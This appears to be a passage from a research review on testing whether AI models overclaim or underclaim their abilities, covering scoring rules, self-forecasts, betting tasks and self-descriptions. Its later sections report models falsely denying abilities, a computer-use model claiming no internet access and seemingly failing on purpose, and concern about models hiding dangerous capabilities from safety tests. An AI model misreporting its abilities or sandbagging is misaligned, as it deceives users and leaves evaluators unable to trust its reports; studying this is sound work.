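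The two experiments differ in their models, their questions and the form of the rule. Several of the models in the January test were small, cheap versions, but size can't fully explain the different results, because GPT-5-mini appears in both papers. It declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring and 1.5% when told to guess, so its abstention rate can change with the prompt. Yet it rarely abstained in the January test, even under heavy penalties. That test's request for a best answer may have had the same effect as the instruction to guess, or the model may handle hard reasoning problems differently from questions of fact. Running both prompts on both sets of questions would show which explanation is right.

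Stating a penalty in the prompt seems to reduce claims to know sometimes, but not yet as far as it should. This is some evidence that training gives models a strong incentive to answer. It is much weaker evidence about how models respond to rewards for claiming to know, since a model that ignores a penalty might still respond to a reward. Whether a model takes a stated reward into account at all needs to be tested separately.

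### Benchmarks that subtract points

Some benchmarks now subtract points for wrong answers. The best known is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. According to Artificial Analysis, right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and refusing leaves it unchanged. A model with as many right answers as wrong ones gets 0. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore equals the 1 point given for a right one, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

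Only four of 40 models scored above zero when the benchmark launched in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The other 36 would have scored at least as high by refusing every question. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8.

A later set of results shows that a model can know more than others without bluffing less. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate. No model ranked in the top three on both measures.

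In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable. Across the 86 models in the new version, scores on the published questions were on average within 0.2 points of scores on the private ones. Models therefore don't seem to have gained much from seeing the published questions in training.

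The main score is a poor measure of overclaiming by itself, because it depends on both how much a model knows and how readily it declines to guess. A model with 50% right, 40% wrong and 10% declined scores 10, the same as a model with 15% right, 5% wrong and 80% declined, although the second gave an eighth as many wrong answers. The Decoder attributes Gemini 3 Pro's lead mainly to its accuracy. Anyone using such a benchmark to study overclaiming needs the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, and should compare the same model under different payoffs.

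### Paying for honest confidence

A threshold reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below t. Asking for a probability reveals more, but a poorly chosen payoff can reward the model for exaggerating its confidence. Suppose a model reports confidence q, and gains q points if it is right and loses q if it is wrong. If it believes it is right with probability p, its expected score is q(2p − 1), so it does best to report 100% whenever p is above 50%.

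A proper scoring rule avoids this, because it gives the best expected score to a report of the true probability. The usual choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better, so subtract it from 1 to get a payoff:

- if the model is right, it earns 1 − (1 − q)²
- if it is wrong, it earns 1 − q²

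Weighting these payoffs by p and 1 − p gives an expected payoff of 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². Only the last term depends on the reported confidence q, and it is zero when q equals p. A model that is 60% sure and reports 90% expects to score 0.09 points less than if it had reported 60%. Bets on the model's own success can also reward it for reporting its actual confidence, if the odds are set with similar care.

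Training can use the same rule. An ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one averages p, the probability that the answer is right, whatever confidence the model states, so it doesn't encourage honest confidence reports. If the trainer subtracts the Brier score from that reward, a model that reports its confidence honestly has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². The expected reward then rises both when the model finds answers more likely to be right and when it reports its confidence more accurately. A penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers could likewise teach a model when to abstain, and varying t while stating it in the prompt would teach the model to adjust its caution to t instead of learning one fixed level.

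Some evidence suggests that the usual rewards harm calibration. In charts reproduced in OpenAI's paper, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training and less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. Damani and colleagues' *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which Wang and colleagues cite, describes an attempt to train models to reason about their uncertainty. Even if such training improves models' confidence figures, the models would also need to act on them. GPT-5-nano would have avoided nearly all its losses on Humanity's Last Exam by acting on the figures it already gave.

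### A temptation of known size

A proper scoring rule also lets a tester tempt a model by an exact amount. Keep the Brier payoff and add a bonus of b times the stated confidence, paid whether or not the model is right. The part of the expected payoff that depends on the report is now

−(q − p)² + bq

The slope of the expected score is −2(q − p) + b, so the score peaks when the reported probability q equals p + b/2, where p is the honest probability. A bonus of b = 0.2 therefore raises the best report by 10 percentage points, from an honest 60% to 70%, for example. This exaggeration increases the expected score by b²/4.

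| Bonus (b) | Best report when 60% sure | Gain per question from exaggerating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0.16 |

The last column matters as much as the middle one. With a bonus of 0.2, a model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.88 points if it reports its confidence honestly and 0.89 if it exaggerates, so ignoring the bonus lowers its score by only about 1%. Multiplying the whole payoff by 100 raises the gain to a full point without changing the best report, so the reward for exaggerating can be varied separately from the amount of exaggeration that earns it.

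Because no report can exceed 100%, a large bonus makes the best report the same for many items. With a bonus of 0.8, it is 100% for every item on which the model is at least 60% sure. High confidence leaves little room for exaggeration even when the bonus is small. A model that reports 95% without a bonus can raise its report by only five points, and six of the ten models in the January test reported more than 84% on average on Humanity's Last Exam. The test should therefore include many items on which the model reports middling confidence without a bonus.

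The model's true p is unknown, so the tester compares its reports on the same items with and without the bonus. If the reports rise by 4 points when a 10-point rise would maximize the expected payoff, the model has made 40% of that rise. The overconfidence gap without the bonus measures any overstatement already there.

The same approach works for a plain choice between answering and abstaining. Adding a bonus g for every attempt, right or wrong, lowers the threshold from t to t − g(1 − t). For example, a bonus of 0.4 lowers a 75% threshold to 65%. A model that maximizes its expected score should then start answering questions when it is between 65% and 75% sure, and keep declining when it is less sure than that. If it also starts answering questions below 65%, the bonus has produced more overclaiming than maximizing the score would.

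## Having models predict and bet on their own success

A model that claims an ability, such as "I can fix this bug", does so before there is an answer to score. To test such claims, a researcher takes many tasks and, for each one, asks the model for the probability that it will succeed, has it attempt the task in a separate session, and grades the result automatically. The researcher then compares the forecasts with the results to calculate the overconfidence gap and the AUROC.

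### Before the attempt or after it

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) started this line of work with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which distinguished two probabilities. P(True) is the probability a model gives that an answer it has written is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability it gives, before proposing any answer, that it will answer a question correctly. The researchers trained models to output P(IK) and scored it against the share of each model's sampled answers that were right. When models were trained this way on trivia, P(IK) partly predicted which mathematics and coding questions they could answer, but it was poorly calibrated on those questions.

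Models don't reliably judge their success better after an attempt than before it, even though they can then check the work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared the two kinds of judgment on 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For the judgment before the attempt, an agent could read the code but not run or change it. For the judgment afterwards, another agent built on the same model reviewed the finished patch.

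| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The earlier forecasts separated successes from failures slightly better for all three models, although none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the reviewer becomes more confident when a patch looks plausible. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence, but with GPT-5.2 Codex the estimates fell by 11 points for working patches and 12 for broken ones, so its ability to tell them apart barely improved.

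Reasoning models make it harder to separate a model's forecasts of success from its judgments of answers it has already worked out. They write out their working before they reply, often where the user can't see it, so a model asked whether it could solve a short problem may solve it first and then judge its answer. The researcher would record that judgment as a forecast and overestimate how well the model predicts its abilities.

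Switching off reasoning keeps a model from working through a task before forecasting its success, but the model then works differently from the one people use. Another option is to forbid the attempt in the prompt. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) tells the model not to compute even intermediate steps, and that it is failing the task if it starts solving the problem. But researchers can't tell whether the model obeyed unless they can see its reasoning. The safest choice is a task too long for the model to finish before it forecasts.

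### Forecasts on short coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues published three experiments in December 2025, using both short and long tasks. The first is the forecasting test on 1,140 short Python tasks mentioned earlier. It covered the Llama, GPT and Claude families, with reasoning switched off.

Among Claude models, overconfidence fell and AUROC tended to rise as general capability increased. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. The Claude family's AUROC started low, however, and most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

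The prompt included a stated incentive against overclaiming, a warning that the model might have to solve the problem later and that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The models were still overconfident. Barkan and colleagues did not test them without the warning, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it helped.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In the second experiment, the models had to act on their forecasts. Each run offered a model nine contracts in sequence, each for one coding task. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model stated its likelihood of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it attempted the task and then learned the result and its running total. Both stayed in view for the remaining contracts.

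If the model's chance of success is p, its expected profit from accepting is

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

If a model predicts an 80% chance of success, that prediction implies an average gain of $0.60 per contract, or $5.40 over nine contracts. If the true chance is 50%, the average gain is zero.

Barkan and colleagues fixed the true chance of success at 50% by drawing tasks from two pools: 271 that every tested model had solved and 193 that every one had failed. They adjusted the pools slightly for two models released later. Each model went through all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine contracts. Accepting or declining every contract therefore earns zero on average, while a perfect forecaster would accept half and earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

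In general, the average profit per contract is (a − b)/2 dollars, where a is the share of solvable tasks the model accepts and b is the share of unsolvable tasks it accepts. A model that accepts every task earns nothing, even if its AUROC is high. If it instead accepted 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it would earn an average of $0.20 per contract without getting better at ranking tasks.

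This is roughly how Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half of what it was offered, and its profits had risen, although its AUROC had not improved. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 had the largest gains, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

No model fully corrected its forecasts. Even on the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was above 50%, although their prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. AUROC improved only slightly for most models and fell for several smaller ones.

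A bet of variable size can reveal more than a yes-or-no prediction. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study, had models stake a fictional currency on whether other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. Bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, and tiny bets were right much less often. Predictions were slightly more accurate when models could bet, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Researchers could use the same design to have models bet on their own answers. The size of a stake depends on a model's caution as well as its confidence, however. If bets pay even money, a model that maximizes expected profit should stake everything whenever it is more than 50% sure.

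### A forecast after every step

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a problem in a real code repository. The agent had up to 70 tool calls and gave a new forecast after each one. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent they were judging the accuracy of its forecasts, not whether it succeeded. These tasks are too long to solve in hidden reasoning, so the researchers could leave reasoning on for four of the ten models.

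All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early and then fell below its starting value. They quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, and their confidence on tasks they went on to fail slowly caught up. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

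Kaddour and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence usually fell during a task. When they asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, confidence fell in 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's runs and 71% of GPT-5.2 Codex's. It fell by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. They told the model to look for signs of confusion in a partial record of the work, which may have prompted the doubt, so the direction of the change seems to depend on how the question is asked as well as on the work.

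### Whether decisions follow the forecasts

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' contract decisions were rational given their stated probabilities. At each level of profit so far, they looked for the confidence threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds reproduced nearly all of each model's decisions. The models were also risk-averse, in that their thresholds were above 50%, the confidence at which a contract breaks even. A model that accepts only when it is more than 70% sure is weighting a lost dollar 2.3 times as heavily as a gained one (0.7 divided by 0.3). Some of this caution may come from the prompt, which told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about.

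Because the contracts always cost a dollar, the check shows that each model kept to a threshold but not whether the threshold moves when the stakes change. The result can therefore be consistent with the January 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which models answered almost every question even when the penalty for a wrong answer rose a thousandfold. A model that always accepts contracts it rates above 70% would pass this check and fail the penalty test.

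The check is also lenient. The researchers fitted the thresholds to the same decisions they were explaining, and a low threshold will always fit a model that accepts nearly everything. Each model also wrote its decision directly after its forecast, which makes it easy to keep the two consistent.

Experience may explain some of the remaining difference, because the models saw their own losses in the contracts but only read about losses in the penalty test. Over the nine contracts, many large models cut their acceptance rate by much more than they lowered their forecasts, so the losses may have raised the chance of success they required before accepting. But GPT-4.1 also saw its own failures and barely changed.

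The tasks also differed. With a contract, a model must decide before starting any work, whereas models in the penalty test could answer immediately and were asked for their best answer. Risk aversion, however, makes the conflict harder to explain, because a risk-averse model should decline more questions as the penalty grows, and the models in the penalty test did not.

Models can follow a threshold when someone states it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models multiple-choice questions and told them to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given level. When the researchers varied the level, the models' abstention followed it. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also strengthened an internal signal of confidence directly, and the model abstained less. (They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B,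 because it hardly ever abstained when given the option.)

So the models' difficulty may lie in working out a threshold from a penalty. This would fit the better results that Kalai and colleagues got when they stated the credit for abstaining, which gives the threshold almost directly. To test this, a researcher could keep the same contracts, vary the loss from ten cents to $100, and state the break-even probability in half the runs. Giving the model a history of losses in some runs and only a description in others would also test the effect of experience.

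### Self-knowledge or knowledge of difficulty

A model can get an AUROC above 0.5 without any self-knowledge. Some questions are hard for almost every model, so a forecast based on surface cues such as topic and length will beat chance. The contracts can't rule this out, because the tested models had either all solved or all failed each task. A model could have made good decisions just by recognizing which tasks are hard for models in general.

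*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tries to separate an internal signal of confidence from cues such as a question's topic, length and rated difficulty. In its Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize its team's score by either answering each question or handing it to a simulated teammate whose record it has seen. The model never reports a confidence figure, so it can't exaggerate one. Ackerman compared each choice with whether the model had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test, controlling for those cues.

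Many of the 17 models showed some sign of an internal signal, but it was weak. The highest correlation was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect, and few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman measured a model's uncertainty by the probabilities it gave to the possible answers instead of by whether it had been right. Surface cues often predicted the models' choices at least as well.

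In almost every test, OpenAI's models were also biased toward answering questions themselves rather than delegating, and some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. The game didn't reward them for looking capable, and delegating would have raised the team's score, so the bias probably comes from training. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same project, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash instead delegated too often.

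Another way to test for self-knowledge is to check whether models predict their own behavior better when the question refers to them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked frontier models to predict their own behavior on particular test items. The predictions were just as accurate when the question no longer referred to the model, and they matched smaller models' behavior about as well as the frontier models' own.

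A model that recognizes hard tasks can also appear to foresee whether a single attempt will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to forecast its success at every step and compared several attempts at the same task to hold difficulty constant. From its first step, the agent could recognize which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In recorded runs, a formula using only the step number and output length predicted success at least as well as the trained forecasts in two of three environments. A test with forecasts at every step should therefore compare forecasts made at the same point in the task, as Barkan and colleagues did.

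### Asking about effort instead

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models do 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence, the effort the task took, their ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. The best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. This somewhat overstates the advantage, because the researchers picked the best of several ratings after seeing the results. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence did better on recall tasks.

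Most of these ratings came after the attempt. In a smaller test, the models considered one or more of the qualities beforehand and could then decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% of the hard questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 35% after considering its confidence, 39% after considering effort, and 42% after considering confidence, effort and ability together. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings were informative, but it rarely acted on them, so its accuracy barely improved in any version of the test.

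Effort ratings were also less optimistic than confidence ratings. Perhaps training rewards models for sounding confident but has distorted their effort ratings less. Nobody has tested this. If it is true, effort ratings could lose this advantage once developers start to train on them.

### Training models to assess themselves

Training can improve a model's forecasts, but it may also change the ability it is forecasting. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to choose "solve" or "delegate" before answering, using labels based on five earlier attempts at each question. They measured the models' ability again after training, because a model that could no longer solve any of the questions would be right to delegate them all.

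Models trained to imitate the bare labels kept, on average, only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Models trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct choice and −1 for an incorrect one, kept about 100% in both and usually made better choices.

An overall rate can be misleading. One of the other versions, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate a stronger model's explanations, chose "solve" for 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its choices were right, so it would have done better by choosing "solve" every time. The version trained by reinforcement learning got 87.8% of its choices right.

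Yang and colleagues also found that models have some knowledge of their own particular abilities. On 722 coding problems, the choices of models trained by reinforcement learning followed their own success rates more closely than those of an unrelated model. Their choices had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with their own success after controlling for the other model's, and 0.04 to 0.09 with the other model's success after controlling for their own. Kadavath and colleagues had found a small effect of the same kind when they compared two similar models trained on different data. Training seems able to teach a model something about its own limits, though most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

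### Results on newer models

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give each a probability (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model then worked on them for almost three weeks, with web search, computation and several copies running in parallel. The researchers removed 13 conjectures that were already solved or badly stated. These included two that the model had solved while compiling the list, for which its probabilities would not have been forecasts.

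| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The forecasts implied about 54 solutions, and the model found nine, all with computer-checked proofs. Those nine are a remarkable result in mathematics, but the forecasts were very poor, with an overconfidence gap of 51 points. The AUROC was 0.71, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way because there were only nine successes. Selecting the problems the model rated most promising also widened the gap, since such a list will include many overrated problems if the model's estimates are partly noise.

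The errors are much smaller on other tests. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a calibration test, Claude Opus 4.6's confidence was off by about 7 points on average and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by 34. A human tester was better calibrated than any of the models.

Newer models also err in different directions. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, then score their own work. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs whose actual scores were below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.

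Opus 5's result may be partly due to how easy it found the tasks. It averaged 96.8% on them, so it could have overrated itself by at most about three points, while any doubt would have counted as underrating. The conjectures had a 10% success rate, which left far more room for overconfidence. A fair comparison between models needs tasks that each model solves about half the time, which the contracts provided.

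## Comparing self-descriptions with measured performance

Models also make claims about themselves that can't be tested with a single task, such as "I'm good at algebra", "I can't draw" or "I'm Claude Opus". To score such a claim, a tester restates it as a number or a yes-or-no statement and compares it with a measurement of the same thing.

| Self-description | Claim to score | What to measure |
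|---|---|---|
| "I'm Claude Opus 5.5" | Yes or no | Which model is running |
| "I'm good at algebra" | "I'd solve 80 of these 100 problems" | The number it solves |
| "I can't draw with text characters" | Yes or no | Whether any prompt gets it to draw |
| "I'm cautious" | "I'd decline 30 of these 100 requests" | The number it declines |

The tester should also state the conditions, such as which tools the model will have. If a model's self-description assumes a calculator but the test doesn't allow one, the model may look overconfident.

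Whether a model appears to misjudge itself can depend on whose ratings its self-ratings are compared with. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) studied models that judge risk assessments of merchants. GPT-5.1 seemed to underrate itself by 0.33 points relative to other models' ratings, but its self-ratings differed from those of 26 human experts by less than 0.1 points, because most of the other models gave higher scores than the experts did. Relative to the experts' ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 overrated themselves by about a point.

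Yes-or-no claims can also change with small details of the question. Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, had four models write scientific, technical and medical tasks that they were confident they could do. The researchers then changed some terms, the language of the instructions and the figures. The models declared between 46% and 79% of the altered tasks infeasible. The researchers conclude that memorized solutions had inflated the models' view of their abilities. But they didn't check whether the models' answers were right, so the models may have overclaimed at first or underclaimed later. Some of the altered tasks may also have been faulty, since another model rewrote the terms and the researchers spot-checked only a tenth of the results.

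### Which model a model thinks it is

Variengien asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models to guess which model they were (*LLMs don't know who they are*, December 5, 2026). Each could give several guesses, with a probability for each. The models could identify their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier (such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or version. Variengien left out the system prompt, the instructions that a chat service puts before the conversation, because it normally includes the model's name. Variengien describes the work as "Quick experimental results", so it is better evidence of a pattern than of its exact size.

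An earlier study, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), found the same pattern in four reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials but never gave their actual model name.

A wrong answer could also mean that the service was running a different model from the one it advertised. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color", which works even when a model can't name itself. Forty answers were enough to pick out the right model from 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. Of the 96 services the researchers checked, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer.

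Getting the version wrong isn't always an overclaim. If Opus 5.5 says it is Opus 5, it probably understates its abilities.

### Estimating general ability

Variengien also asked models to estimate their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks into one scale. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Haiku is Anthropic's smallest tier.

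The models then had free access to the web and could write code to test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came when a model worked out when its training data ended and assumed that it must be a model released after that date.

A model might underestimate its value on this index because it doesn't know the scale or because it misjudges its own abilities. As Epoch AI notes, an index value by itself is an abstract number, and a model's training text can include values only for earlier models. A model might know that it can do very hard mathematics but not know which index value that corresponds to. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark, so a tester could ask a model to predict both its index value and its benchmark scores. A model that predicts its benchmark scores well but puts its index value too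 low has misjudged the scale.

Another possible explanation for the failure to update is that the models gave themselves uninformative tests. A model that passes ten easy tests learns little about its limits. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) provides some evidence that models are bad at finding questions that are hard for them. When researchers asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably fail, nearly all wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew. But the instructions also required the models to provide the correct answer, which makes the task nearly impossible. A cleaner version of Variengien's test would be to give the model its results on a fixed set of hard tasks and check whether its estimate changes.

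### Underestimating in general, overconfident on single tasks

The general estimates were too low, and the forecasts for single tasks were mostly too high. A model can make both errors, even on the same tasks.

Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems. When asked how many it would solve, it answers 45, which is 15 too few. When asked for its probability of solving each problem, it gives an average of 80%, so its overconfidence gap is +20 percentage points. Those probabilities imply 80 successes, 35 more than its overall estimate. A tester can detect this inconsistency before the model attempts any problems.

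This could happen because the questions require different evidence. A model has to judge what kind of system it is to answer the general question, but it can examine the task itself when forecasting its performance on one task. It may then become confident because it easily generates a plausible approach.

In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. In other domains it tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favored one answer over the others. This suggests that in those other domains, a model that would give the same wrong answer every time would be confident of being right, even if it described itself modestly in general.

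Part of the conflict may also arise because the index ranks a model against other models, whereas a forecast is about whether the model will succeed. A model could underestimate its rank and still overestimate how many open conjectures it can settle, because the conjectures are so hard. The evidence for the two errors comes from separate experiments, mostly on different models. Asking the same model for both kinds of estimate on the same 100 tasks would show how often the errors occur together.

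### Whether self-descriptions come from text about older models

Variengien proposes that models may base their view of themselves more on outside evidence, such as text about earlier leading models, than on their own behavior. Training now includes millions of attempts at very hard tasks, yet the models seem not to remember what those attempts revealed about them.

If this is right, a strong model and a weak one trained on similar text should describe themselves similarly, as Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 did. It would also explain why the models changed their estimates more after finding the end date of their training data than after testing themselves, since they can infer their generation from that date.

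Models' mistakes about identity also tend toward names that are common in text. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts to test whether models keep a consistent identity. Models that claimed another maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models who had written a text. Only four ever named themselves, and the guesses heavily favored GPT and Claude, which the models often associated with high-quality writing. Both results suggest that famous models influence these answers, but neither shows that older models do.

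A simpler explanation fits much of the same evidence. A model with almost no information about its own ability might give a middling estimate, which would be too low for a strong model and too high for a weak one. The earlier results on dated facts, where GPT-5 underclaimed and two Qwen models overclaimed, fit either explanation.

Models seem to have some information about themselves that these descriptions leave out. Ackerman found that they could make some use of their own confidence in a game that never asked them to report it. Researchers dispute how much of this information comes from inside the model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two kinds of experiment that others had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, models predicted labels derived from their own internal states, but classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. In the other,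 models had to detect tampering with their internal states, but couldn't reliably distinguish it from changes to the input.

If models have little access to their internal states, their self-descriptions must come largely from elsewhere, but the source could as easily be direct training by the developer as old text. Training on invented documents, the method Højmark and colleagues used to study graders, could test Variengien's proposal. One copy of a model would be trained on documents describing current AI systems as weak programmers, and another on documents describing them as excellent ones. If Variengien is right, the copies should then rate their own programming differently, even if they do equally well on a programming test.

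### Saying "I can't" instead of "I won't"

Whether a model underclaims can also depend on what the user asks about. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* (2025) describes asking Claude 3 Sonnet whether it could draw various things with text characters. The question was about ability, "morality aside", and the model didn't have to draw anything. It said it could draw a cat, a mango and a person skiing. It said it had no ability to draw a bomb, death or tear gas, and often added that it couldn't create images of any kind.

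Anthropic chose the published examples by hand. Each pair it tested had one pleasant and one unpleasant subject. About three quarters of the pairs produced this split, and none produced the reverse. The word "physically" in the prompt may have made the model uncertain about its abilities, so that its answer depended on the subject.

Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved similarly when asked to search GitHub, a site for sharing code. It listed results for "delicious fish" but said it couldn't search for "rotten fish". It had no internet access, so the refusal was literally true, and the list was the overclaim, if there was one. In the drawing test, by contrast, the false statements were the denials, so counting only overclaims would miss them.

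The same problem appears in any test that counts only one kind of error. Take three imaginary models that can each do 60 of 100 tasks and must say "I can" or "I can't" to each:

| Model | "I can", true | "I can", false (overclaims) | "I can't", false (underclaims) | "I can't", true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Evasive | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Erratic | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

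The evasive model makes no overclaims, so a test that counts only overclaims would give it the same honesty score as the accurate model. Subtracting underclaims from overclaims would give the erratic model the same score as the accurate one, because its errors cancel out. The tester has to report both counts. Otherwise, a prompt change that makes a model deny more of its abilities could look like an improvement in honesty.

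Underclaims are also harder to establish in one respect, because a model that avoids a task may also do it badly on purpose. A single success proves "I can't" false, but a failure doesn't prove it true. During early tests of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, a researcher asked it to find photos of him online. It said it couldn't access the internet, though other runs had been browsing Wikipedia for hours. When asked to click on Firefox, it clicked on the text editor beside it. Evaluators can get around this problem by testing the same skill with an innocuous request, such as drawing a round ball with a short string on top instead of a bomb.

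These models are long out of date, and Anthropic noted in the same post that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not deny that it could draw with text. The underclaims researchers have found since, such as the low index estimates and Claude Opus 5's low marks for its own work, did not involve unpleasant subjects, so they don't show whether newer models still present refusals as inability. Anthropic's main concern was that a model might hide dangerous abilities in a safety test, leading its developer to release it with too few safeguards.

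### When self-reports predict behavior

Models also describe their tendencies, such as how honest or cautious they are. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared such self-reports with behavior in 11 models on four tasks. They asked each model about specific intentions, such as whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game, and then had it do the task. They ran each model under 54 settings, varying the system prompt and the randomness of its output, and calculated the correlation between its self-reports and its behavior.

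| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Excluding implicit bias, the correlation between models' self-descriptions and their behavior within one conversation averaged 0.40, about as high as for people's stated intentions. On implicit bias, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them, as the researchers had expected from studies of people.

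When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall. On sycophancy, the models' self-reports stayed fairly stable between the two arrangements, but their behavior changed, apparently because the questionnaire was in view in one of them. Testers checking whether a self-description is accurate should therefore collect it in a conversation separate from the task.

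General questions about personality did worse, predicting almost nothing even within one conversation. Questions written specifically for language models don't necessarily solve this. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked models about habits such as adding disclaimers and refusing harmless requests, then had 151 people rate samples of their answers. Across five traits, the models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation for wordiness was higher, at 0.40, but even that figure is uncertain with only 25 models.

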